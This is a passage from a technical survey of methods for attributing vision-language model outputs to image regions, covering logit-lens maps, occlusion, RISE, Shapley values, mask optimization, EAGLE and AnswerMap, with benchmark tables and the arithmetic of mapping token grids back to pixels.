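$$E = \frac{\sum_k r_k A_k}{\sum_k r_k}, \qquad r_k = (w \cdot h_k)^+.$$

The weight $r_k$ is large if the state at token $k$ favours the word being explained. Earlier copies of the same token get zero weight, so that a second "fork" does not erase its own map. TAM then finds the multiple $s$ of $E$ that comes closest to the word's raw map $A$ in squared error, and subtracts it:

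$$s = \frac{A \cdot E}{E \cdot E}, \qquad A' = A - sE.$$

Suppose the patches show a fork, a plate, a table and a wall, the raw map for "fork" is (5, 4, 1, 0), and the weighted average of the earlier maps is (1, 5, 1, 0). Then $s$ = 26/27 ≈ 0.96, and the difference is (4.04, −0.81, 0.04, 0). Setting negative values to zero leaves only the fork patch bright.

The rank Gaussian filter then removes isolated bright cells. It sorts the nine values in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood and averages them with weights that are highest at the median and fall off with distance in rank. The weights spread out as the values vary more relative to their mean. If the values are similar, the result is close to the median. For a single 9 among eight zeros, the filter gives about 0.5 when the weights are scaled to sum to one, compared with 0 for the median and 1 for a plain average.

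On Qwen2-VL-2B's captions of COCO photographs, the raw map scored 30.1% on F1-IoU, which combines how well the map overlaps the named objects with how dark it stays for function words. Subtraction alone raised the score to 33.8%, the filter alone to 31.6%, and both together to 39.1%. On object overlap alone, TAM scored 27.4%, AttnLRP 9.9%, and raw attention 8.2%.

Li and colleagues also ran what they call a placebo test, replacing the word's raw map with that of a random earlier word. Object overlap fell to 6.2%, which they interpret as evidence of a causal effect. The drop is good evidence that the maps are specific to their words, but the test changed only the maps, so it doesn't show what caused the model to write those words.

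### Several views and the opposite weighting

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses another problem with logit-lens maps, which can scatter the evidence for an object into fragments that depend on where the grid lines fall. This happens because each visual token mixes information from an area wider than its cell, but the map assigns the token's whole score to that cell.

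Their first step, Evidence Recomposition, makes copies of the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size, so a patch covers a different share of the image in each copy. It computes a map for the same word from each copy, projects the maps onto the original grid, rescales their values to a common range and averages them. A cell that scores 0.9 in one copy and 0 in the other two drops to 0.3, while a cell that scores 0.6 in all three stays at 0.6.

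The second step, Predictive Context Residualization, subtracts a weighted average of the earlier words' maps, as TAM does, but chooses the weights differently. It compares the model's 50 likeliest next words at each earlier position $k$ with those at the position being explained, using a measure called rank-biased overlap:

$$r_k = (1-p)\sum_{d} p^{\,d-1}\, \frac{|R_k(d) \cap R(d)|}{d}.$$

$R_k(d)$ and $R(d)$ are the top $d$ words in the two lists, and $p$ = 0.8 gives more weight to the highest ranks. An earlier map's weight is proportional to $1 - r_k$, so the maps from positions with the least similar predictions count most. Liang and colleagues reason that positions with similar predictions are more likely to share real evidence with the word, and that subtracting their maps would remove that evidence. TAM's weighting, by contrast, favours related words.

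They compared the different subtractions on Qwen2-VL-2B, with the rank Gaussian filter in every case.

| What the method subtracts | Object overlap | Dark function words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.8 | 43.3 | 31.6 |
| Plain average of earlier maps | 27.8 | 49.9 | 35.7 |
| Average favouring related words (TAM) | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |
| Average favouring dissimilar predictions | 27.1 | 91.4 | 41.8 |
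| The same, with three views (full method) | 29.4 | 91.6 | 44.5 |

With a single view, all three subtractions give nearly the same object overlap, and the plain average is slightly ahead. For objects, the weighting of earlier words apparently matters little as long as the method removes what the maps have in common. The weighting mostly affects how dark the maps for function words are, and a dark map for "a" may be unfaithful. For object words, subtraction removed 83% of the map's total score outside the object's outline, but also 58% of the score inside it.

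Deletion and insertion tests are more informative about faithfulness. Liang and colleagues kept the caption fixed and removed the highest-ranked 10%, 20% or 30% of the image, or restored the same share to a degraded copy. The table shows how much the log-probability of object words fell after deletion or rose after insertion, so higher is better in every column. ERCR is the full method.

| Model | Map | Deletion 10% | 20% | 30% | Insertion 10% | 20% | 30% |
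|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Raw | 0.87 | 1.54 | 1.96 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.74 |
| | TAM | 0.94 | 1.59 | 2.18 | 2.00 | 2.58 | 2.79 |
| | ERCR | 1.21 | 1.89 | 2.40 | 2.21 | 2.70 | 2.83 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | Raw | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 2.99 |
| | TAM | 0.76 | 1.28 | 1.79 | 2.58 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| | ERCR | 1.04 | 1.68 | 2.20 | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.90 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Raw | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 1.22 | 2.29 | 2.91 |
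| | TAM | 1.07 | 1.63 | 2.02 | 2.79 | 3.40 | 3.66 |
| | ERCR | 1.24 | 1.82 | 2.27 | 3.02 | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| InternVL3-2B | Raw | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 2.37 | 3.87 | 4.79 |
| | TAM | 0.97 | 1.86 | 2.57 | 3.83 | 5.02 | 5.49 |
| | ERCR | 1.26 | 2.19 | 2.94 | 4.44 | 5.36 | 5.66 |

ERCR is best throughout, although its lead in insertion is small by the 30% mark. On the InternVL models, the raw map trails TAM by more than TAM trails ERCR. On InternVL2.5-8B, deleting the raw map's top tenth divides the word's probability by only 1.1, compared with 2.9 for TAM and 3.5 for ERCR. Cleaning up the map therefore improves more than its appearance, although the comparison doesn't separate the effects of subtraction and smoothing. The three views add little time, at 1.9 seconds per caption against 1.6 for TAM.

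### From a readable word to a cause

*Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) treats the finished map as showing where the model grounds a word in the image, but the calculation alone doesn't establish this. TAM reads the visual tokens' final states, which have no effect on the answer because the next word depends only on the last position after the last layer. These states are informative only if they resemble the information used for the answer from the same patches in earlier layers.

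The question cannot affect the visual tokens either, so LLaVA-1.5's raw map for "Yes" is the same whether the question is "Is there a dog?" or "Is there a cat?". TAM's map can differ between the two questions, but only because of the maps it subtracts. This may partly explain why, in Wahba and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, TAM beat raw attention at outlining nouns in captions but did worse in the deletion test on answers to questions.

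*VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) tested whether the answer uses the words that the logit lens reads from image patches, by asking Qwen3-VL-8B about text shown in an image. Blocking attention to that text at different depths showed that the answer drew on it between layers 14 and 30 of 36. The words did not appear among the lens's top five predictions for their patches until layer 24, and they reached half their peak rate at layer 30. By then the answer had already drawn about 81% of what it took from the image. This share ranged from 61% to 99% across four sizes of Qwen3-VL.

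In a second test, Shi used 253 questions whose answers the model could transcribe from the image. The answer's words reached the top five at a peak of 17% of their visual tokens, whether the model answered correctly or wrongly. A logit-lens map of the right answer would therefore look much the same in both cases. At the position that produces the answer, however, the right answer entered the top five in some layer for 98% of correct responses but only 68% of wrong ones.

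Shi also copied the late states, in which the words are readable, into layers 12 to 20. Accuracy fell by 13.8 to 32.7 points, so making the words readable earlier did not help. But moving states to a different layer may reduce accuracy for other reasons, and results may differ for objects and printed text.

Readable information can go unused elsewhere too. When Neo and colleagues read background patches, they found numbers that might be object counts, but removing those patches' tokens did not change the model's description. In *MicroLens* (2026), a text-only model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Texas" is readable at two positions, but editing the model's internal states showed that it computes the capital from only one of them.

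To diagnose errors, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare attention maps with TAM maps in *SPD-Faith Bench*. They infer after-the-fact rationalization when a model attends to the right region but describes it wrongly. But a model that encoded the right evidence and failed to use it could produce the same maps.

The case for logit-lens maps is that a readable word can mark the right place in the image without being the cause of the answer. Neo and colleagues' experiments support this for objects. Replacing the tokens at and around an object removed it from 72% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, while replacing a slightly larger number of tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients removed it from 49%. They also blocked the last position from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours while the model answered questions such as "What is on the bed?". Blocking this attention in the first ten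 layers had no effect, but blocking it in layers 15 to 24 cut performance to 82% of its normal level, and blocking it in every layer cut performance to 67%. The model therefore takes some of the information for its answer directly from the object's place in the grid, which is where a good logit-lens map is bright.

Veikherman and colleagues provide evidence that readable information is at least easier to use. When a model answered wrongly, they increased the text's attention to the object in question. This corrected 25.2% of errors when their logit-lens classifier had detected the right evidence, and 12% when it had not.

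Together with Liang and colleagues' deletion results, these experiments support using logit-lens maps as a reasonable guide to the evidence for an object named in a caption. The maps are a much weaker guide to the evidence for answers to questions, because the right word can be just as readable from the image tokens when the model answers incorrectly.

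## Removing parts of the image and watching the answer

If an answer depends on a region of the image, removing that region should change the answer's probability. Methods based on this idea make few assumptions about how information moves through the model, and some need no access to its internal states. But they must replace the region with something, and the choice of replacement can affect the result.

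### Changing the pixels

The simplest option is to paint over the region before the image encoder runs. The model then recomputes everything from the edited image, so painting over a dog also removes any trace of it from the neighbouring visual tokens. The number of tokens, their positions and the question stay the same. Under teacher forcing, the answer text does too.

But a painted area can still convey a shape. For example, a grey patch cut along a dog's outline is shaped like a dog. Petsiuk and colleagues note that when an oval piece of a photograph is restored to a plain canvas, a classifier may label it a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges but leaves coarse colours and shapes, and they found that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. They therefore used a constant colour for deletion and blur for insertion.

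An assistant may comment on the patch. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL described a truck as "partially obscured by a large black shape" that seemed to have been edited into the photo.

How much the fill matters varies between methods. Xing and colleagues optimize a mask that blends the image with an uninformative copy. On MMVP, their insertion area for LLaVA-1.5 was 0.811 with a blurred copy, 0.696 with random noise and 0.644 with a blank image. In *AnswerMap*'s deletion test, switching from grey to blur raised the share of changed answers only from 53.4% to 54.0%.

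Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, argue that blur can preserve a region's meaning and that a block of colour adds new meaning. They instead use inpainting, where an image generator (Stable Diffusion 2) fills the hole with realistic content. The generator works from an assistant's list of what should and shouldn't appear in the image to make the correct answer false. This avoids an obvious hole but adds evidence against the answer. If the generator puts a cat where the dog was, the probability of "dog" falls partly because of the cat.

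Even with a perfectly neutral fill, the model may be able to use the surroundings to guess what is missing. In an example from *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 90B kept referring to content after it was masked. GPT-4o more often changed its answer or declined to reason without the evidence.

### Replacing visual tokens or blocking attention to them

A researcher can also overwrite the region's visual tokens before they enter the language model, without changing the photograph. Neo and colleagues replaced them with the average visual token from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They chose an average because visual tokens have much larger norms than word tokens, so a vector of zeros would be an unusual input. However, the average of many vectors generally has a smaller norm than a typical one, so it may be somewhat unusual too. *Tracing the Evidence* removes words of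 the question by replacing them with the padding token. Software normally masks this token from attention, so it is also an unfamiliar input when left unmasked.

Overwriting a token doesn't remove the information the encoder has already mixed into neighbouring tokens. The next table shows how often LLaVA-1.5 failed to identify an object it had originally identified. The token counts are averages for the first two tests.

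| Tokens replaced | Number | Object missing from description | "Yes" changed to "No" | Question answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and one-token border | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and two-token border | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Random | 60 | 7% | 0% | 1% |

Adding a border one token wide more than doubled the effect in every test. Much of the usable information about an object therefore lies just outside its outline, so a test that replaces only the object's own tokens will underestimate how much the answer depends on the object. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) checks for this in questions about spatial relations by shrinking or widening the object's mask by one token. The effect also depends on the task. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) made the same kind of replacement in three models and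 found that it harmed object localization more than classification.

The third option is attention knockout, which keeps every token. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, set the attention scores for a region's tokens to minus infinity in all layers and heads, so that no position can attend to them. This needs no replacement vector, but the model can still use information about the region that the encoder has spread to neighbouring tokens.

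Softmax redistributes the blocked attention, so the answer may also change partly because a head attends more to the sofa than it normally would.

The result depends on which positions the researcher blocks from attending to the region. In Neo and colleagues' test, blocking only the last position's attention to the object and its border left LLaVA-1.5 with 67% of its performance. Replacing the object and border tokens left it with 13% on the same 100 questions. The last position could still get the information indirectly, for example through words in the question that had attended to the object. A small effect from blocking one route is therefore weak evidence that the region doesn't matter.

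Changing pixels is the best way to test a claim that an answer depends on part of a photograph. The other two interventions are better for finding where the language model gets information the encoder has already extracted.

### Two dogs and one region at a time

The oldest removal method, occlusion, hides one region at a time and records the change. For a region $R_k$ and a token $a_t$, the score is usually

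$$\Delta_k = \log p(a_t \mid I, Q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}) - \log p(a_t \mid I \setminus R_k, Q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

*DocAttriBench* (2026) uses a similar score for questions about documents. It measures how much the answer's perplexity rises when a region is hidden. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so if that average rises from 0.1 to 1.1, the perplexity rises from about 1.1 to 3.0. Occlusion suits this task when the answer, such as an invoice number, appears only once on the page.

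Hiding one region at a time works badly when the evidence appears twice, as in the photograph with two dogs. Suppose that "dog" has a probability of 0.9 if at least one dog is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Hiding either dog alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so each dog scores zero, the same as the sofa, although hiding both would lower the probability by 0.8. Neo and colleagues avoided the problem by using only photographs with a single instance of the object.

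Repeating the search doesn't necessarily help. Jojic and colleagues divide the image into segments, find the one whose replacement most lowers confidence in the correct answer, and repeat until replacing another segment no longer lowers it. If two dogs in separate segments each support the answer, replacing either one alone may not lower confidence, so the search stops in the first round without finding a region. They tried 5,000 examples with two judge models, kept only the regions on which both agreed, and obtained 2,019 usable labels. Some examples may have yielded no label because the evidence was redundant, the judges disagreed, or the judges could answer the question without the image.

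### Averaging over random masks

RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' method, hides many regions at once in random combinations. A pixel's score is the average target over the masks that leave the pixel visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big] \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda).$$

Here $f$ is the target, $M_i$ is one of $N$ random masks, and $\lambda$ is a pixel. In the example with two dogs, suppose each mask keeps each region with probability one half. Whenever the left dog is visible, "dog" has a probability of 0.9, so the left dog scores 0.9, and so does the right dog. When the sofa is visible, at least one dog is visible three quarters of the time, so the sofa scores 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Both dogs now score higher than the sofa, but only by 0.2. With three dogs, the background would score 0.8, and the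 difference would be 0.1.

Measuring such small differences takes many masks. With 100 masks, the sofa's average would be based on about 50 of them and have a standard error of roughly 0.05, a quarter of the difference between dog and sofa. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one classifier and 8,000 for another, and some of their maps were still noisy.

To make each mask, they draw a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. This avoids hiding pixels independently, which can change a classifier's output erratically. The enlarged mask also contains intermediate values, which dim pixels instead of hiding them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that a pixel's score equals the average prediction with that pixel included only if one ignores this dimming.

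On ImageNet photographs, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727 for the classifier ResNet50, compared with 0.142 and 0.662 for occlusion with a sliding window. Petsiuk and colleagues also applied RISE to a captioning model, using teacher forcing. The same procedure would work for a current assistant, but it would take a lot of compute because a model with billions of parameters has to run thousands of times.

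### Sharing the effect with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For attribution, the players are regions and the winnings are the target. A region's value is the average change in the target when the region joins a set of visible regions, with every set size given equal weight:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{q=0}^{N-1} \binom{N-1}{q}^{-1} \sum_{|S| = q,\; i \notin S} \big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

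This is the same as revealing the regions in every possible order and averaging what each region adds. The left dog adds 0.8 if it is revealed before the right dog and nothing if it is revealed after, so its value is 0.4. The table compares the three scores for the invented photograph.

| Method | Left dog | Right dog | Sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (fall in probability) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
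| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The Shapley values sum to 0.8, the full effect of the image on the word. They can't be used to tell that either dog alone would have been enough, because two regions that each independently added 0.4 would get the same values.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models*, estimate Shapley values for assistants by dividing the image into a 12 by 12 grid. The 144 patches have about 10⁴³ possible subsets, so an exact calculation is impractical. They hide random sets of patches in 1,000 copies of the image and record the probability of the original answer for each copy. They then train a two-layer network to predict that probability from a list of 144 ones and zeros marking which patches are visible. To estimate the Shapley values, they sample sets of patches and run this small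 network, which is far faster than the assistant.

The resulting values describe the small network, so their accuracy depends on how well it fits. The fit may be poor for sets of patches that the random masks rarely produce. If the masks keep each patch with probability one half, almost all of them leave between 54 and 90 patches visible, but the Shapley formula gives as much weight to sets of five patches as to sets of 72.

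The maps nevertheless do well in deletion tests. On POPE, removing the highest-ranked 10% of the image sharply lowered the probability of the answer, while removing the other 90% barely changed it. Zhu and colleagues also asked people to choose the three patches that mattered most to their own answers. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the brightest patch in their map was on average 0.9 patch widths from the nearest human choice, compared with 3.6 for LVLM-Interpret, so the maps are also fairly plausible. Computing one map for this model takes about 150 seconds on four RTX 4090 processors.

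### Optimizing a mask

The search for important regions can also be an optimization problem. Xing and colleagues adapt iGOS++, a method from image classification, by looking for a mask $M$ that minimizes

$$f\big(I \odot M + \tilde{I} \odot (1-M)\big) - f\big(I \odot (1-M) + \tilde{I} \odot M\big) + g(M).$$

$\tilde{I}$ is the blurred image, and $f$ is the summed log-probability of the words that depend on the image. The first term uses the original pixels where $M$ is 1 and the blurred pixels where $M$ is 0. Important pixels end up with low values of $M$ because blurring them should lower the first term by making the answer unlikely, and showing only them should raise the quantity subtracted in the second term by making the answer likely. The penalty $g$ favours a small, smooth region.

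If the image shows two dogs, blurring only one leaves the first term high. Marking both therefore gives a better score, as long as the gain outweighs the penalty for the larger area.

The optimization uses gradients with respect to the mask, so it needs access to the model. It can also settle on a poor solution, because many masks are better than their close neighbours without being the best. To reduce this risk, Xing and colleagues start with an extra penalty that makes the problem smoother, then gradually remove it. The original iGOS++ optimizes separate masks for deletion and insertion and then combines them. Using a single mask cut the time per example from 19.1 to 7.4 seconds but made most scores slightly worse. On MMStar, for example, the deletion area rose from 0.279 to 0.292.

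On MMVP with LLaVA-1.5, the single mask had a deletion area of 0.366, compared with 0.778 for the Chefer update, and an insertion area of 0.811, compared with 0.418. Because the mask is applied to the photograph, the method also works on Cambrian, which combines four image encoders. Xing and colleagues could not run the Chefer update on that model.

The search directly optimizes the effects of removing and restoring pixels, which the two curves also measure. This partly explains its lead over methods that were not designed for these curves. The same applies to EAGLE, Chen and colleagues' method.

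### EAGLE's search

EAGLE divides the image into 64 superpixels, which are small groups of adjacent pixels with similar colours. It then looks for an order in which to reveal them. The score of a set of regions $S$ adds Chen and colleagues' measures of sufficiency and necessity:

$$F(S) = \sum_{t} p(a_t \mid S, Q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}) + \sum_{t} \big(1 - p(a_t \mid V \setminus S, Q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\big),$$

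where the sums run over the tokens being explained and $V$ is the set of all regions.

The search is greedy. It scores each region by itself and keeps the one with the highest score, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining region gives the highest score when combined with those already chosen. Ordering $N$ regions this way takes $N(N+1)/2$ evaluations, or 2,080 for 64 regions. Each evaluation runs the model twice, once with only the chosen regions and once with only the rest.

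In the photograph with two dogs, each dog alone scores 0.9 + (1 − 0.9) = 1.0, and the sofa scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the search picks the left dog first, adding the right dog raises the score to 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, while adding the sofa leaves it at 1.0. The search therefore ranks both dogs above the sofa, which occlusion did not do.

The heat map may not show this result. The published algorithm gives the first region the highest brightness, then lowers the brightness at each step by the amount the score changed. Adding the second dog changes the score by 0.8, so its brightness is 0.8 below the first region's. Adding the sofa doesn't change the score, so the sofa has the same brightness as the second dog. The order in which EAGLE picked the regions is more informative here than the colours.

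Both parts of the score contribute. For captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, sufficiency alone gave an insertion area of 0.698 and a deletion area of 0.525. Necessity alone gave 0.618 and 0.461, and the sum gave 0.701 and 0.460. Using 36 regions instead of 64 gave 0.687 and 0.459 with only 666 evaluations, which seems a good trade-off for most purposes.

The following table compares methods on single object words in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions. The fifth column gives the Pointing Game score, which is how often the brightest point fell inside the object's box.

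| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Memory | Pointing Game | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.406 | 0.404 | 36.7 GB | 24.7% | 17 s |
| iGOS++ | 0.409 | 0.381 | 93.1 GB | 66.2% | 34 s |
| Token Activation Map | 0.386 | 0.416 | 16.6 GB | 18.2% | 2 s |
| EAGLE | 0.640 | 0.205 | 16.3 GB | 80.5% | 283 s |

EAGLE finds much smaller sets of regions that determine the word, but it is much slower. For whole captions, it took 258 seconds and 16 GB of memory, compared with 15 seconds and 37 GB for LLaVA-CAM. EAGLE uses less memory because it doesn't compute gradients.

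Chen and colleagues report that EAGLE beats Token Activation Map in the Pointing Game by 36.4 percentage points for boxes and 42.6 for outlines, averaged over three models. LLaVA-1.5 raises the average considerably because Token Activation Map does unusually badly on it. The margin for boxes is 62 points on that model, compared with 24 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 23 on InternVL3.5-4B.

For whole answers, EAGLE's gains are larger on captions than on questions when every token is counted. On captions, its insertion area was on average 20.0% higher than the best competitor's and its deletion area 13.4% lower. On questions, the corresponding gains are about 5% and 4%. They rise to 20.6% and 8.1% when only the tokens most sensitive to the image are counted.

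EAGLE needs the probability of a fixed answer under many altered images, but not the model's internal states. A commercial service that returns probabilities only for text the model has just generated does not provide the probabilities EAGLE needs.

### Showing the model one strip at a time

*AnswerMap*, from September 2026, replaces removal with a series of simpler questions. It cuts the image into $K$ horizontal and $K$ vertical bands and shows the model each band alone, asking whether the thing in the user's query is present. From the logits for "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the reply, it computes

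$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}.$$

The second formula is an outer product, which scores each cell in a grid by multiplying its row's probability by its column's. If the row containing a dog gets 0.9, the column containing it gets 0.8, and every other row and column gets 0.1, the dog's cell scores 0.72. The other cells in its row score 0.09, and cells outside both its row and its column score 0.01.

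An 8 by 8 map takes 16 queries, while occlusion on the same grid takes 65, one for each cell and one for the full image. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the 16 queries take 0.41 seconds and occlusion takes 1.80 seconds. The method needs only the probabilities of the answer's first word, and *AnswerMap* includes example maps for GPT-6-sol, a closed model, made through its public interface.

The bands must be wide enough for their contents to be recognizable. On one set of examples, the maps agreed best with the model's own pointing when there were six bands in each direction, and hardly agreed at all when there were 40. Multiplying a map made with three bands in each direction by one made with five takes 16 queries in total, and it did slightly better than any single grid.

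*AnswerMap* uses two tests. In the first, the model points to the thing described in the query, and the AUC is the probability that the map scores the cell containing that point above a random cell, so 0.5 is chance. The second, the deletion test, greys out the eight highest-scoring of the 64 cells and counts how many correct answers change. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B on object descriptions from RefCOCOg, questions about text in pictures from TextVQA, and questions about objects and relations from GQA.

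| Map | Pointing AUC | Changed answers, TextVQA | Changed answers, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 by 8 | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Chefer relevancy | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Token Activation Map | 0.693 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The pointing test had two controls that kept the model's point fixed. The first replaced the photograph with a blank image and gave an AUC of exactly 0.5, which is almost guaranteed because identical bands get identical answers. The second, more informative control made the map from another example's photograph and gave an AUC of 0.475, so the words of the query alone don't determine where the map is bright.

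However, the pointing test comes close to measuring plausibility. Qwen3-VL-4B's point was inside the correct box for 94.5% of the descriptions, so a map that matches the model's point will nearly always locate the object too. Cases where the model points to the wrong place would be a stricter test.

The deletion test is stronger evidence that a region influences the answer, but on other models *AnswerMap* scores only slightly higher than occlusion. Removing the region *AnswerMap* identified changed 51.1% of TextVQA answers on Qwen3-VL-8B (50.3% for occlusion), 45.8% on Qwen3-VL-30B (45.0%) and 50.4% on InternVL3.5-8B (50.0%). *AnswerMap*'s clear advantage in this test is that it needs a quarter as many queries as occlusion.

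Removing part of an image can itself mislead a model, so a changed answer is poor evidence that the original answer depended on the removed region. In a further analysis, some TextVQA answers stayed the same when the whole image was removed, so the model didn't need the image for them. Greying out *AnswerMap*'s region still changed 22.0% of these answers on Qwen3-VL-4B, compared with 2.4% for a random region. A plausible explanation is that the model makes a good guess when there is no image, but reads other text in the picture when only the relevant text is hidden.

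### Does a yes/no question explain the original answer?

*AnswerMap* prompts the model with questions that differ from the user's and don't mention the model's answer, so the map for "What brand is the camera?" is the same whether the model replied "Canon" or "Nikon". In the deletion test, the prompt includes the benchmark's question verbatim, so the model has to judge whether a question is "present" in a strip. The model apparently looks for relevant content instead, since the resulting regions affect many answers.

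The text is identical for every strip, so the position of a bright spot must come from the image, but the original answer may not have come from it. A model can recognize a camera in a strip and still have answered "Canon" because Canon is a common brand. *AnswerMap* tested whether the brightest value in the map could predict which answers needed the image, and the AUC was 0.49, no better than chance.

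Evidence that spans several bands is also hard to attribute. To decide whether a dog is bigger than a cat, the model has to compare the two, and a single band may show only one of them or part of each. The map may still mark both animals, but it cannot show that the answer depended on comparing them.

The map is therefore best understood as showing where the model finds something relevant to the query when given only one strip. This is a claim about whether a strip is sufficient to answer a related question. Before using the map to explain a particular answer, it is sensible to delete the region and ask the original question again, as *AnswerMap*'s second test does.

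The outer product also introduces false spots when the query matches two separate places. If one dog is in row 2 and column 2, another is in row 6 and column 7, and all four of these bands get 0.9, then the dogs' cells each score 0.81. The cell in row 2 and column 7 and the cell in row 6 and column 2 also score 0.81, though they contain no dog. The map shows which rows and columns contain dogs but not how they pair up. Combining several grids does not solve this, because the combined map is still a row profile multiplied by a column profile. The false spots don't appear if the two dogs are in the same row or column. Otherwise, showing the model each of the four bright cells separately could identify the real ones with four more queries, provided that the cells are large enough for a dog to be recognizable.

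## Mapping token scores back to pixels

Most attribution methods that don't edit the photograph produce one score per visual token. Drawing those scores as a heat map means reversing everything the software did to the photograph before the language model received it. A mistake in this reversal can put a bright spot on the wrong object even if every score is right.

### The 24 by 24 grid

LLaVA-1.5's 576 scores fill the grid row by row. Each cell covers 14 by 14 pixels of the 336-pixel square that the encoder received, but most photographs aren't square. Neo and colleagues describe LLaVA-1.5's input as cropped to a square, while *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* describes it as padded. Both versions are in use, and they need different corrections. The cell in column $c$ and row $r$, counting from zero, starts at

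$$x = \frac{14c}{s} - o_x, \qquad y = \frac{14r}{s} - o_y,$$

where $s$ is the factor by which the software resized the image, and $o_x$ and $o_y$ are the widths of the padding on the left and at the top. They are negative if the software cropped the image instead.

For a photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high, centred padding adds 80 pixels above and below, so $s$ is 336/640 = 0.525. Cropping removes 80 pixels from each side, so $s$ is 336/480 = 0.7. The table shows where the cell with $c = r = 3$ falls in the photograph.

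| Treatment | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|
| Padded | 80–107 | 0–27 |
| Cropped | 140–160 | 60–80 |
| Grid stretched over the photograph, no correction | 80–107 | 60–80 |

With padding, the top three and bottom three rows of the grid (144 of the 576 tokens) contain none of the photograph. Their scores should be removed before the colours are scaled, because one high score in the padding would make the whole photograph look dark. With cropping, the model never received the outer strips, so leaving them blank is more accurate than colouring them as unimportant.

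The software then enlarges the grid. Nearest-neighbour upsampling gives every pixel its cell's score, so the cells stay visible as squares. Bilinear upsampling blends neighbouring cells, which makes the map look much more precise than it is. If one cell scores 1 and its neighbours score 0, blending produces a round spot that peaks at the cell's centre. The part brighter than 0.5 covers only 61% of the cell, which makes the evidence look smaller than a cell, but the score contains no information about where in the cell the evidence lies.

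Real detail requires more visual tokens. *Zoom Where the Answer Looks* (2026) gave models the same images at several resolutions, teacher-forced the correct answers to 300 questions, and drew a window around the area with the most attention. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the window covered 54% of the marked evidence with 98 visual tokens, 70% with 392 and 83% with 1,568. The window also grew from 6% to 9% of the image, which may explain part of the gain. The share of attention on the evidence hardly changed (0.28 to 0.27), so the finer grid improved only the placement of the attention.

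### Merged tokens

Many newer models merge neighbouring patches to shorten the input. In its published configuration, Qwen2-VL uses patches 14 pixels wide and merges each 2 by 2 block into one visual token, which covers 28 by 28 pixels. The software first rounds each side of the image to a multiple of 28. A 640 by 480 photograph becomes 644 by 476 pixels, or 46 by 34 patches, and merging leaves a grid of 23 by 17 tokens, or 391 in total.

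The image has no padding to undo, but resizing made it slightly wider and reduced its height, so each direction needs its own scale factor. The software reports the grid size in patches before merging, so both dimensions have to be halved. Swapping rows and columns is a worse mistake than forgetting to halve them, because a grid with 17 columns and 23 rows also holds 391 scores, and the scrambled map can still look plausible.

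A model that merges patches can still produce a finer map than LLaVA-1.5. On a 1,280 by 960 photograph, a Qwen2-VL token covers about 28 pixels in each direction, while a LLaVA-1.5 token covers about 53 if the image is padded. Qwen3-VL uses 16-pixel patches, so its tokens cover 32 pixels.

A merged token's score applies to all four of its patches. In a heatmap, the four patches can have the same colour. If the scores are shares of attention to be summed inside an object's outline, each patch should get a quarter of the token's score. The map can't show which of the four patches mattered, because the network combined them before the language model received them.

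InternVL models merge tokens in the same way and call the step pixel shuffle. InternVL3.5 works on squares of 448 by 448 pixels. Each square yields a 16 by 16 grid of tokens after merging, so a token again covers 28 by 28 pixels of its square.

### Tiles and an overview

InternVL3.5 also cuts large images into tiles and encodes each separately. It adds a thumbnail, which is the whole image shrunk to 448 by 448 pixels. Every region therefore has tokens from both a tile and the thumbnail.

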